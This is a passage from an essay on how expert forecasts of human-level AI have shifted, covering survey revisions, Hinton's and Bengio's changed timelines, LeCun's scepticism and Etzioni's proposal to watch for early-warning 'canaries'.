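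Researchers have also erred in the other direction. Grace and colleagues repeated 18 forecasts of specific tasks from the 2016 survey in 2022 and 2023. The later respondents gave later dates for 15 of them and earlier dates for three, so the 2016 respondents now look too hopeful about many of the tasks. Part of the shift may be illusory, because the organisers kept every task on the list, including any that AI had already managed, and a respondent who hadn't heard of the success would still have named a future year.

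### Eminent people change their minds

According to Walsh, Hinton was one of the Fellows who answered in 2016. By May 2023 he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and he wrote on Twitter that he now expected machines to overtake people in 5 to 20 years, "but without much confidence". That range runs from 2028 to 2043, so most of it falls before 2041, 25 years after the Fellows were polled. He would probably have chosen "more than 25 years" in 2016, but by 2023 "10–25 years" would have fit his view better.

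Hinton was too optimistic about AI on a narrower question. In 2016 he told an audience in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. Five years later, software could match radiologists at reading some kinds of scan, but hospitals still needed radiologists. Hinton later judged that in 2016 he had been too pessimistic about machine intelligence in general.

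Bengio also shortened his estimate. He told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that he and other researchers had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and now believed it could be a few years or decades away. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award (computing's highest honour) with Hinton and Bengio for their work on deep learning, has not made the same shift and still maintains that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. The three have similar honours, belong to roughly the same scientific generation and made their names with the same method, so those traits can't explain their disagreement.

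It was reasonable for Hinton and Bengio to change their minds when AI systems did things they hadn't expected, and a researcher whose forecast dates never moved between 2016 and 2023 would need a good reason. But a poll of eminent people goes out of date, just as a broad survey does. At least one of the most distinguished Fellows who responded probably no longer agrees with his own answers. We can't tell from public reversals how many others have changed their minds, because Fellows who still hold their 2016 views have little reason to say so publicly.

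Etzioni has remained sceptical. In a 2020 article for MIT Technology Review, he proposed watching for "canaries", smaller breakthroughs such as fully self-driving cars that would warn people that human-level AI was approaching. In June 2023 he told the New York Times that "hypothetical" was a polite word for talk of existential risk.

The canaries are a better argument than the poll because they don't depend on anyone's eminence, and anyone can check whether a car drives itself. They also address Russell's objection to waiting until a danger is close before preparing for it, since a reliable warning would make waiting less reckless. But the warning would have to come early enough for people to finish preparing, and nobody knows how many years would separate the last canary from superintelligence.
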